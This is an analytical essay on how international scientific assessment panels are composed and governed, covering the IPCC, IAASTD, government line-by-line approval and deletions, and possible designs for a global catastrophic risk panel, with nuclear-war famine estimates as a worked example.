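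The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which ran from 2001 to 2005, fell between the two. The bodies overseeing four environmental treaties told its organisers what information they wanted, and governments reviewed the drafts. But a board drawn from science, business, campaign groups, international organisations and governments had the final say. In 2006 the Royal Society thought the findings had made little difference outside their own field, though it was too early to tell. The assessment did help lead to IPBES, so governments seem to have liked it enough to want a permanent version that they controlled.

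### A mixed board for agriculture

Watson and Gitay recommended a new model in which governments make the decisions in plenary but share the bureau with companies, campaign groups and others. They expected this to give everyone a sense of ownership. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which Watson later directed, tested the idea.

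Governments endorsed the plan for IAASTD at a meeting in Nairobi in September 2004, according to its *Preface*, with the World Bank and six UN-linked bodies as sponsors. Scoones (2009) records in *The politics of global assessments* that more than 400 scientists took part. They examined how farming research and technology could reduce hunger and poverty without damaging the environment.

Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report* says that Syngenta and CropLife International, the pesticide industry's association, withdrew from the IAASTD in early 2008, shortly before the final draft appeared. Governments met in Johannesburg that April to approve the summary. IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary* lists 58 that did so, including Brazil, China, France, India and the United Kingdom. Australia, Canada and the United States did not approve it in full.

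The three governments gave their reasons in IAASTD's *Reservations on Synthesis Report*. Australia could not agree with "all assertions and options in the report". Canada was concerned about balance and the policy suggestions, and the United States had "specific and substantive concerns" about each of the reports. All three still joined a statement that called the work a valuable contribution.

All three countries export a great deal of food, and the assessment gave little support to genetically modified crops or freer farm trade. Economic interest therefore probably explains more of their refusal than the design of the bureau does. It cannot be the full explanation, because Brazil also exported food and grew such crops on a large scale, yet approved the assessment. IAASTD shows that a government can take part for four years and still refuse to endorse the result. The approval of 58 of the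 61 governments present is limited evidence of wider acceptance, because only about a third of the UN's members attended.

Approval also did not make the assessment useful. In *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010), the World Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group concluded that agricultural technology was too ambitious a subject for this kind of exercise. It thought the assessment gave decision makers too little new knowledge for the money spent.

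### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC's working groups usually have about five days to approve a summary. Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* describes these sessions, drawing on interviews and meeting records. Staff project the text on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion, while its authors sit with the chair on the podium. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each one still fits the underlying chapter. If delegates can't agree, the chair sends the authors and the countries concerned to a smaller group to find other wording. Some delegates send a photograph of a new sentence to their capital, or telephone a minister, before they reply. Delegates may still be discussing the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day, and most sessions end with a sleepless night.

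Most government interventions change a word or the order of sentences. Some make the text clearer, while others weaken it. During the approval of the 2022 summary on mitigation, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages about cutting emissions, which would have limited those passages to fossil fuels burned without capturing the carbon dioxide. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during the session, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make it harder to use.

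Governments dislike objecting alone, which gives the authors some protection. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation objected to wording that a small group had settled in its absence. When the lead author Ben Santer lost his temper, the head of the delegation told him that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named as a dissenter in a footnote. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried and failed to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. A government that consents to avoid a footnote may remain unconvinced, but others can still quote the agreed sentence.

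Many governments hardly take part in these sessions, so they can own the text only in a formal sense. An average of 111 governments attended the approval of the IPCC's synthesis reports, out of a membership that now stands at 195. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of those sessions, 104 were typically represented by a single delegate. For the sixth assessment's three working group reports, Hughes counted how often published summaries of the meetings mentioned each government:

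- the European Union and its member states: 24 per cent of recorded interventions
- India: 15 per cent
- Saudi Arabia: 11 per cent
- the United States: 9 per cent.

Only about 30 governments took part regularly, but a small country can sometimes make itself heard with outside help. Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6 per cent of the interventions, often in support of the authors. Three of the four delegates Saint Kitts and Nevis sent to the session on the latest synthesis report came from Climate Analytics, a research institute.

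### The figures deleted in 2014

In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed the breakdown of greenhouse gas emissions by country income group from the draft summary of the IPCC's Working Group III report. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had used a simpler division between developed countries, which had to cut their emissions, and developing countries, which did not. Grouping countries by income separated fast-growing emitters such as China from the poorest countries, at a time when governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement.

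Both sides cited facts in their written comments on the draft. One comment, which Hughes associates with the developed countries' position, objected to the statement that those countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change because of their past emissions. It pointed out that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft concentrated on the years from 2000 to 2010 and neglected earlier emissions and emissions per person. The choice of period and grouping changes which countries look responsible, and no measurement can determine which choice is fair.

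A small group argued over the income categories for three days without reaching agreement. Delegates then deleted four figures and all the paragraphs that went with them so that they could finish the summary. Opponents of the categories said openly that they objected because policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations on the new agreement.

That explanation is some of the best evidence for the ownership argument, because governments would hardly spend three days fighting over figures they could later ignore. But it also shows a drawback of government approval, since the more likely a text is to bind governments, the more reason they have to remove whatever might hurt them.

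The deleted material remained in the underlying chapters, and some authors published the missing figures in the journal Science. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped draft the section on international cooperation, complained to the bureau about the cuts to that section and later posted the deleted text on his blog. Researchers could still find everything, but officials and journalists who read only the summary would not see the deleted material.

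Bennett, Reid and colleagues, in *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* (2026), say that government involvement gives assessments legitimacy, but warn that it can lead to "vague, non-threatening conclusions" and to summaries that play down urgency. De Pryck similarly considers the IPCC's message politically inoffensive because it is general and does not blame anyone. Neither work compares approved and unapproved texts on the same evidence, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some approved sentences are very specific, as the next case shows.

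### Approved in October, not welcomed in December

Governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and they approved its summary at a meeting in South Korea in October 2018. One finding in the summary was that keeping to that limit, with little or no overshoot, would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030.

Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The talks work by consensus, so four countries were enough to block that wording. The summit's final decision instead welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use it.

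The four governments belonged to the panel that had approved the summary, so approval does not prevent a government from declining to endorse the findings later. The United States had already stated in October that its acceptance of the report did not imply endorsement of the findings. Hughes interprets the Saudi refusal as an attempt to dampen the report's reception. "Welcoming" the findings might also have increased the pressure on each country to promise deeper cuts, which the IPCC's approval did not do directly.

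The refusal had less effect than its supporters may have hoped. At the Glasgow summit in 2021, all the parties to the Paris Agreement, including the four, adopted a decision that repeated the figure of 45 per cent by 2030. Approval in 2018 may have made the figure easier to agree on, because nobody had to negotiate it from scratch. The change of president probably mattered more to the American position. This suggests that governments can use an approved text for years if they want to, but that it does little to constrain those that don't.

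### What about the public and scientists?

None of these studies measures whether the public trusts a panel more when governments are involved. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing the same report to randomly chosen groups. They could tell some groups that governments had approved the summary and others that scientists alone had written it, then compare how much each group believed the report.

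Surveys on related questions are only weak evidence. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019 how federal funding affected their trust in research findings, about half said it made no difference, and slightly more said it lowered their trust than raised it. But funding a study is different from approving a summary, and the answer could be the opposite in a country where people trust their government more.

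The IPCC's experience suggests that government approval gives a panel little protection in a scandal. Governments had approved the summaries of the 2007 assessment, but the IPCC still faced controversy over its mistake about Himalayan glaciers and needed the academies' 2010 review to help restore confidence.

Scientists have more reason than governments to be wary of government approval, because they see what it removes. In August 2021 the activist group Scientist Rebellion leaked a draft of the IPCC's summary on mitigation because it feared that governments would weaken the text. Such protests are unusual, and the approval procedure does not seem to have driven scientists away in large numbers, as the latest call for authors attracted more nominees than either of the previous two. It probably helps that authors keep control of the chapters, which other scientists can check and cite without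 relying on the negotiated summary.

### Commissioning, approving or nominating?

Governments can commission an assessment, approve its wording or nominate its experts. They do all three for the IPCC and IPBES, so we cannot tell from those panels' success which one matters. Other assessments did not involve governments in all three ways.

| Assessment | Did governments or treaty bodies ask for it? | Who settled the final summary? | How did governments respond? |
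|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessments, from 1981 | Not at first; governments later suggested topics | Experts | Used them as the scientific basis for the ozone treaties |
| Global Biodiversity Assessment, 1995 | No; scientists set the scope | Experts | Largely ignored it |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, 2005 | Yes, through four treaties | A mixed board | Made limited use of it at first; later founded IPBES |
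| IAASTD, 2008 | Yes | Governments | 58 approved the summary; three had reservations |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C, 2018 | Yes | Governments | Four refused to welcome it; all later agreed to a decision with its main figure |
| IPBES global assessment, 2019 | Yes | Governments | Cited it in the 2022 biodiversity agreement |

The ozone assessments are the main evidence against the need for line-by-line government approval. Experts had final say over their content, yet Watson and Gitay rate them as highly influential with governments, companies and consumers. But ozone was an easier subject, because the evidence was solid, the public feared skin cancer, and a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Governments might have been less ready to act on an expert-run report about fossil fuels.

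Of the forms of government involvement, nomination has the least evidence that it makes findings more likely to be accepted. Bolin's argument that countries distrust assessments written without their own scientists is plausible, but no case isolates this effect. American scientists helped write the 1.5°C report, yet their government would not welcome it. The 117 votes for the UN's AI panel don't show that governments will accept its findings, since they were voting on its members before it had any.

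There is better evidence that government approval makes findings more likely to be accepted. Governments' behaviour in Berlin suggests that they expect approved wording to matter, and the 45 per cent figure shows that such wording can last. But the benefits of approval are less well documented than its costs, and there is no pair of similar assessments, one approved by governments and one not, that would show whether approval made the difference.

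The evidence that government involvement helps acceptance is strongest for commissioning, although it comes from a handful of cases that differ in subject, budget and decade. Governments ignored the assessment whose scope scientists had set without consulting them. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment did consult them and was at least somewhat better received. A government that has asked a question has a reason to read the answer, but it may still dislike that answer, as the United States did with both IAASTD and the report on 1.5°C.

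## How should a panel on global catastrophic risk be composed?

The most detailed published plan for a panel on global catastrophic risk, Bressler and Alstott's *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (2023), proposed a UN body that would assess only risks of human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. Governments would commission its reports and, through their delegates, choose its leaders. Each member state would send one delegate, who would be both a diplomat and a scientific representative. The delegates would elect a chair and three vice-chairs from different disciplines, with at least one vice-chair from a developed economy and one from a developing economy. They would also elect a five-member board for each working group, with at least two members from developed economies and two from developing economies.

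Each working group's board would choose two leaders for a report, again one from each kind of economy, and those leaders would recruit the authors with the board's consent. Governments would not nominate authors, so ministries would have less influence over who writes a chapter than they have at the IPCC.

Governments would have more influence over what the panel studies and publishes. Of the delegates who vote within a month, 90 per cent would have to approve a topic. Later, every line of the summary for policymakers, including its policy recommendations, would need 90 per cent endorsement. If all 193 UN members voted on a topic, 20 could block it. If fewer than 90 voted in time, the nine nuclear-armed states could block a report on nuclear war. Bressler and Alstott want the panel to convey disagreement among experts instead of seeking consensus, but it would be hard to get a contested finding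 approved under this rule.

When the plan appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter worried that a panel modelled on the IPCC would make these risks as politically divisive as climate change and give populists who resent international experts an obvious target. The reply was that the IPCC had not caused the divisions over climate, and that many opponents of climate policy are careful to say they accept its main findings. The American vote against the UN's AI panel in 2026 lends some support to the commenter's worry. Someone in the discussion also admitted that they knew of nobody working on the plan.

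The International Environment Forum's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* makes a looser proposal for a permanent technical body, independent of governments, that would advise the UN using methods from the insurance industry. Related advisory bodies would choose people mainly for their professional credentials. But insurers learn from past losses, and most kinds of global catastrophe have caused few or none.

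### Two tracks for AI

The closest comparable design comes from a workshop on AI that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They recommended two:

- a UN process on the IPCC model, in which scientists and governments would write broad reports together over several years
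- a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, over which independent academics would have editorial control and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

They wanted the yearly report to have a permanent host outside the UN and compared three candidates. The network of government AI safety institutes was too small and too closely aligned with the West, and the OECD had experience but a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, looked more independent, but it is often funded one project at a time.

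Governments did not follow this advice. The UN panel they created in 2025 is led by scientists and has no plenary, so there are now two expert-led assessments of AI and no intergovernmental one. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might weaken the content on risk and still fail to gain political legitimacy. It is too early to say whether they were right.

Other comparisons of global risks don't use a standing panel. In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life people could lose to each up to 2100. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest, according to Benton's *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026). The UN's Global Risk Report is instead based on a survey of 1,300 people in government, business, civil society and the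 UN itself. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of them expected a large-scale war within a year. A survey of that size includes many more viewpoints than a committee can, but it measures people's fears, which may be influenced by the news.

### A small field with few funders

The IPCC can choose from thousands of nominees because climate research is a very large field. Research on global catastrophic risk is tiny by comparison. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched an open catalogue of publications for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", found 3,437 documents and kept 1,105 for review. The field had grown from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but a panel with as many authors as the IPCC would still have four authors for every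 document the field produces in a year.

The people who write these documents are also concentrated in a few places:

- Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60 per cent of the publications, and few authors worked outside the OECD.
- Many of the most prolific authors worked at four institutions: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed.
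- About 75 per cent of authors were men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman.

The search missed relevant work that uses neither term. Nuclear war, for example, did not form its own cluster in the results, although climate scientists have studied its effects since the 1980s. The figures are therefore a better description of people who identify with the field than of everyone a panel could use. Several of the people who did the counting also work at ALLFED or the Cambridge centre.

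Funding is harder to measure, but a few foundations appear repeatedly. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the field's largest donor. It supported the Future of Humanity Institute, much of the recent university research on nuclear winter, and the 2023 forecasting project on AI. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, paid for the literature review and survey behind *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR). *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a book chapter, began as a survey of existing institutions that researchers at the Cambridge centre wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation.

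The same people also recur. Luke Kemp also worked on the study of publications, and Malou Estier is credited in the UN report and co-wrote the Carnegie paper. None of this is improper, but a catastrophic-risk panel's authors, reviewers and outside critics could easily be colleagues and depend on the same donor. A strict rule against shared funding might exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

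Specialists in catastrophic risk often disagree about whether to trust models, historical analogies or personal judgement, whereas climate scientists have compared their models for decades. Another difference from climate is that some states own the weapons the panel would assess and keep the most useful information about them secret.

### One question: how many people could starve after a nuclear war?

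Published estimates of how many people could lack food two years after a nuclear war run from 0.26 billion to 5.3 billion, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). The lowest figure is for a regional war whose fires put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the highest is for a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes there. To reach such a figure, researchers have to estimate in turn how many warheads explode, how much burns, how much soot rises above the rain, how far the soot cools the Earth, how much harvests shrink and how people share the remaining food.

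Scientists disagree most sharply about the soot. Ross (2025) shows in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they tend to divide by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally find that a nuclear war could cause severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, generally doubt it. Ross, a historian, thinks the laboratories' interests explain much of the divide, because the case for weapons capable of a successful first strike is weaker if the smoke would starve the attacker too.

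His evidence shows a pattern but doesn't establish its cause, because people who already doubt the danger may be more willing to work at a weapons laboratory. University researchers have convictions too. In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University estimated that more than 5 billion people would die of hunger after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Her co-author Alan Robock drew a political lesson in *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), saying, "We must prevent a nuclear war from ever happening."

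Food is the other large uncertainty. ALLFED studies crops and other foods that could make up for failed harvests, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* presents such adaptation as crucial to the long-term toll. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the American security organisation NTI, starts from the danger that even a limited exchange could set off failures of trade, water and power far from the explosions. Experts in soot, emergency food and supply chains could therefore give different answers without disagreeing about any fact.

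The table applies three designs to the starvation question. The word "probably" marks an inference.

| | Government-nominated, with line-by-line approval | Open-call appointment | Academy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Probably weapons scientists and officials from nuclear states, with some university researchers | In the UN's panel, 21 people from many fields, including weapons scientists and a nuclear-winter researcher | In an American study of 2025, 15 experts who all worked in the United States |
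| Who can block | Any member government | No government, but the Secretary-General chooses the members | No government, but the sponsor can limit the question |
| What the report can say | Probably estimates in the chapters and a general warning in the summary | Probably a range of estimates for different wars | The American study gave no estimate; an international one probably could |
| Who rejects it | Probably Russia, Britain and France, by staying out or refusing to approve | Probably the same three, and perhaps the United States | Probably Russia and China, if the members are all American |

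#### If governments nominate and approve

No intergovernmental panel on nuclear war exists, so this case is inferred from how the IPCC works. The American, Russian and Chinese governments would probably nominate people from their weapons institutes, who have security clearances and powerful computers. Universities with observer status could nominate Xia or Robock. A bureau that wanted a range of views would probably assign both groups to the same chapter.

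That chapter could include the full range of estimates, but governments would find it much harder to agree on the summary. Researchers usually model a regional war as one between India and Pakistan, and neither government is likely to approve a sentence saying it would starve a quarter of a billion people. In Berlin in 2014, governments deleted income groups from a climate summary because the figures might be used against them, and they would have stronger reasons to delete these estimates. They might accept a sentence such as "a large nuclear war could severely reduce food supplies in many countries".

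Russia, Britain and France voted against a UN study that they would not even have had to approve, so they would probably refuse to join this panel or use it to delay. But if all the nuclear states approved an estimate, none of them could easily dismiss it later. Of the three designs, this one is the least likely to produce an estimate, but it could produce the most useful one.

#### If the Secretary-General appoints

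The UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war shows who might take part after an open call. Besides governments, the UN General Assembly encouraged scientific and academic institutions to nominate candidates. The United Nations list of members includes people with very different connections to the subject:

- Georgiy Stenchikov has written studies of nuclear winter with Robock.
- Manvendra Dubey works at Los Alamos.
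- Zhao Wuwen works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.
- Sébastien Philippe advises the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

Nobody on the list works at an institution in Russia, India or Pakistan. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), so its answer on starvation is unknown. It will probably give a range, because Stenchikov and Dubey are on opposite sides of the dispute about soot. In 2023 Dubey told an American committee that scientists should be "very even handed" about the effects of nuclear weapons. Ross criticises this as a preference for moderate estimates.

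No government can edit the report, but several can ignore it. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained in the 2024 committee vote on creating the panel, according to Reaching Critical Will. These states could quote deputy chair Masao Tomonaga's remark about annihilation and his view, reported by The Nation, that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible "without breaking away from nuclear deterrence policies". Critics on the other side could point to the two members from weapons institutes. China voted for the panel and has a weapons scientist on it, so it would probably find the report harder to dismiss.

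#### If academies choose

The US National Academies have already used a version of this design. Congress asked them to review research on the environmental effects of nuclear war, and they published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, paid for the study. According to the National Academies, one of the committee's 15 members worked at Lawrence Livermore and one of its two co-chairs worked at Oak Ridge, which are both government laboratories. The committee did not include Robock, Xia or Jon Reisner, who led the best-known Los Alamos study that disputes severe cooling. Part of the work used classified information, which only members with a clearance could see.

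The committee described four possible wars, from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads, and listed what scientists do not know at each step. It ran no models of its own, did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes, and gave no estimate of starvation. It asked American agencies to organise projects in which different teams would run their models on the same inputs. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the academies presented the study together with the weapons agency and advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

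This caution can be explained without blaming the sponsor, because academy committees usually review research without producing new estimates, and uncertainty builds up from one step to the next. An international group had been bolder in 1985, when about 300 scientists from some 30 countries, brought together by the International Council of Scientific Unions, concluded that famine after a large nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. The academy model can therefore produce a strong answer, at least when the committee is international and its task allows one.

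All three panels could avoid part of the dispute by giving conditional answers. Ross notes that researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth substantially. A panel could estimate how many people would lack food if 5, 50 or 150 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere, and report separately how likely its members consider each amount. Readers could then see that the weapons laboratories and the universities disagree much more about fires than about harvests.

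### Mixed designs and their weaknesses

A mixed design could take independent authors from the open call and have a plenary of governments set the questions, with no power to edit or delete findings. This resembles the yearly AI report that Pouget and colleagues proposed. Governments would still commission the report, which seems to help them accept its findings. However, they can also control an assessment through its questions. The UN's AI panel may not study military AI, and Congress left radioactive fallout out of the American study. If the plenary decided by consensus, a single nuclear state could keep starvation off the agenda. A two-thirds vote would prevent that, but governments that lost the vote would feel little duty to accept the report.

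Regional quotas could apply to the officers alone, so that every region helps to choose the authors but no chapter has to include someone from each. The bureau could then be diverse while most of the authors were British or American. The nuclear war panel suggests that this is avoidable. Only four of its 21 members work in the United States or Britain, a much smaller share than those countries have of publications on catastrophic risk. The UN found the others by looking for doctors, crop scientists and radiation specialists. But it had to consider geography when choosing all 21 members, so its success also supports extending regional targets to authors.

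Having several nomination routes would allow a panel to consider scientists whose governments refuse to nominate critics of their weapons. Governments, academies, universities and the experts themselves could all put names forward, with no limit on any route. More routes also produce more candidates, which gives more power to whoever selects among them, as on the AI panel. An elected committee should therefore choose the members and publish its reasons and each member's nomination route.

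Rotation would stop one group of colleagues from running the panel for decades. The AI panel's terms all end together, so its whole membership could change at once. A panel of 30 could instead replace ten members every two years, with each member serving a single six-year term. Nobody would then have to please an official to win reappointment. But some specialisms are so small that the panel would run out of people to appoint. It could keep former members as reviewers or contributing authors, but they would then continue to influence the text.

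Generalist forecasters could check the estimates of specialists who may have entered the field because they already feared the worst. To help predict starvation after a nuclear war, they could estimate how much of its arsenal a country would use or how many governments would ban food exports, which depend more on human behaviour than on physics. But nobody can score their forecasts of a nuclear war that has not happened, and their numbers could make a guess look more precise than it is. A panel should therefore publish their estimates separately from the specialists' and never average the two.

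Published dissent would let Dubey and Stenchikov, for example, sign the same report without pretending to agree. In the first version of the AI safety report, the Irish representative recorded a concern that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". The note was of little use to readers because it did not identify a finding that was wrong. More seriously, a government or company needs only one ally on the panel to make a solid finding look doubtful. In the 1980s the weapons physicist Edward Teller argued that nobody could be sure how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, without directly denying that it could. A panel could require dissenters to name the finding they dispute, cite their evidence and give their own estimate.

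Multi-year funding would protect a panel from the kind of crisis that the IPCC's trust fund faces every year. Bressler and Alstott expected their panel to be cheap and cited an IPCC budget of about 4.5 million dollars a year, roughly half of what the IPCC planned to spend in 2026. They wanted rich countries with seats on a working group's board to pay for its staff, which would link board seats to funding. Foundations could commit money for longer, but the most likely donors already pay for the research that the panel would judge. A nuclear state could then say that one donor had bought both the research and the panel's conclusions. Limiting each donor's share to, for example, 10 per cent would weaken that charge, but the panel would then need at least ten donors willing to commit for a full cycle.
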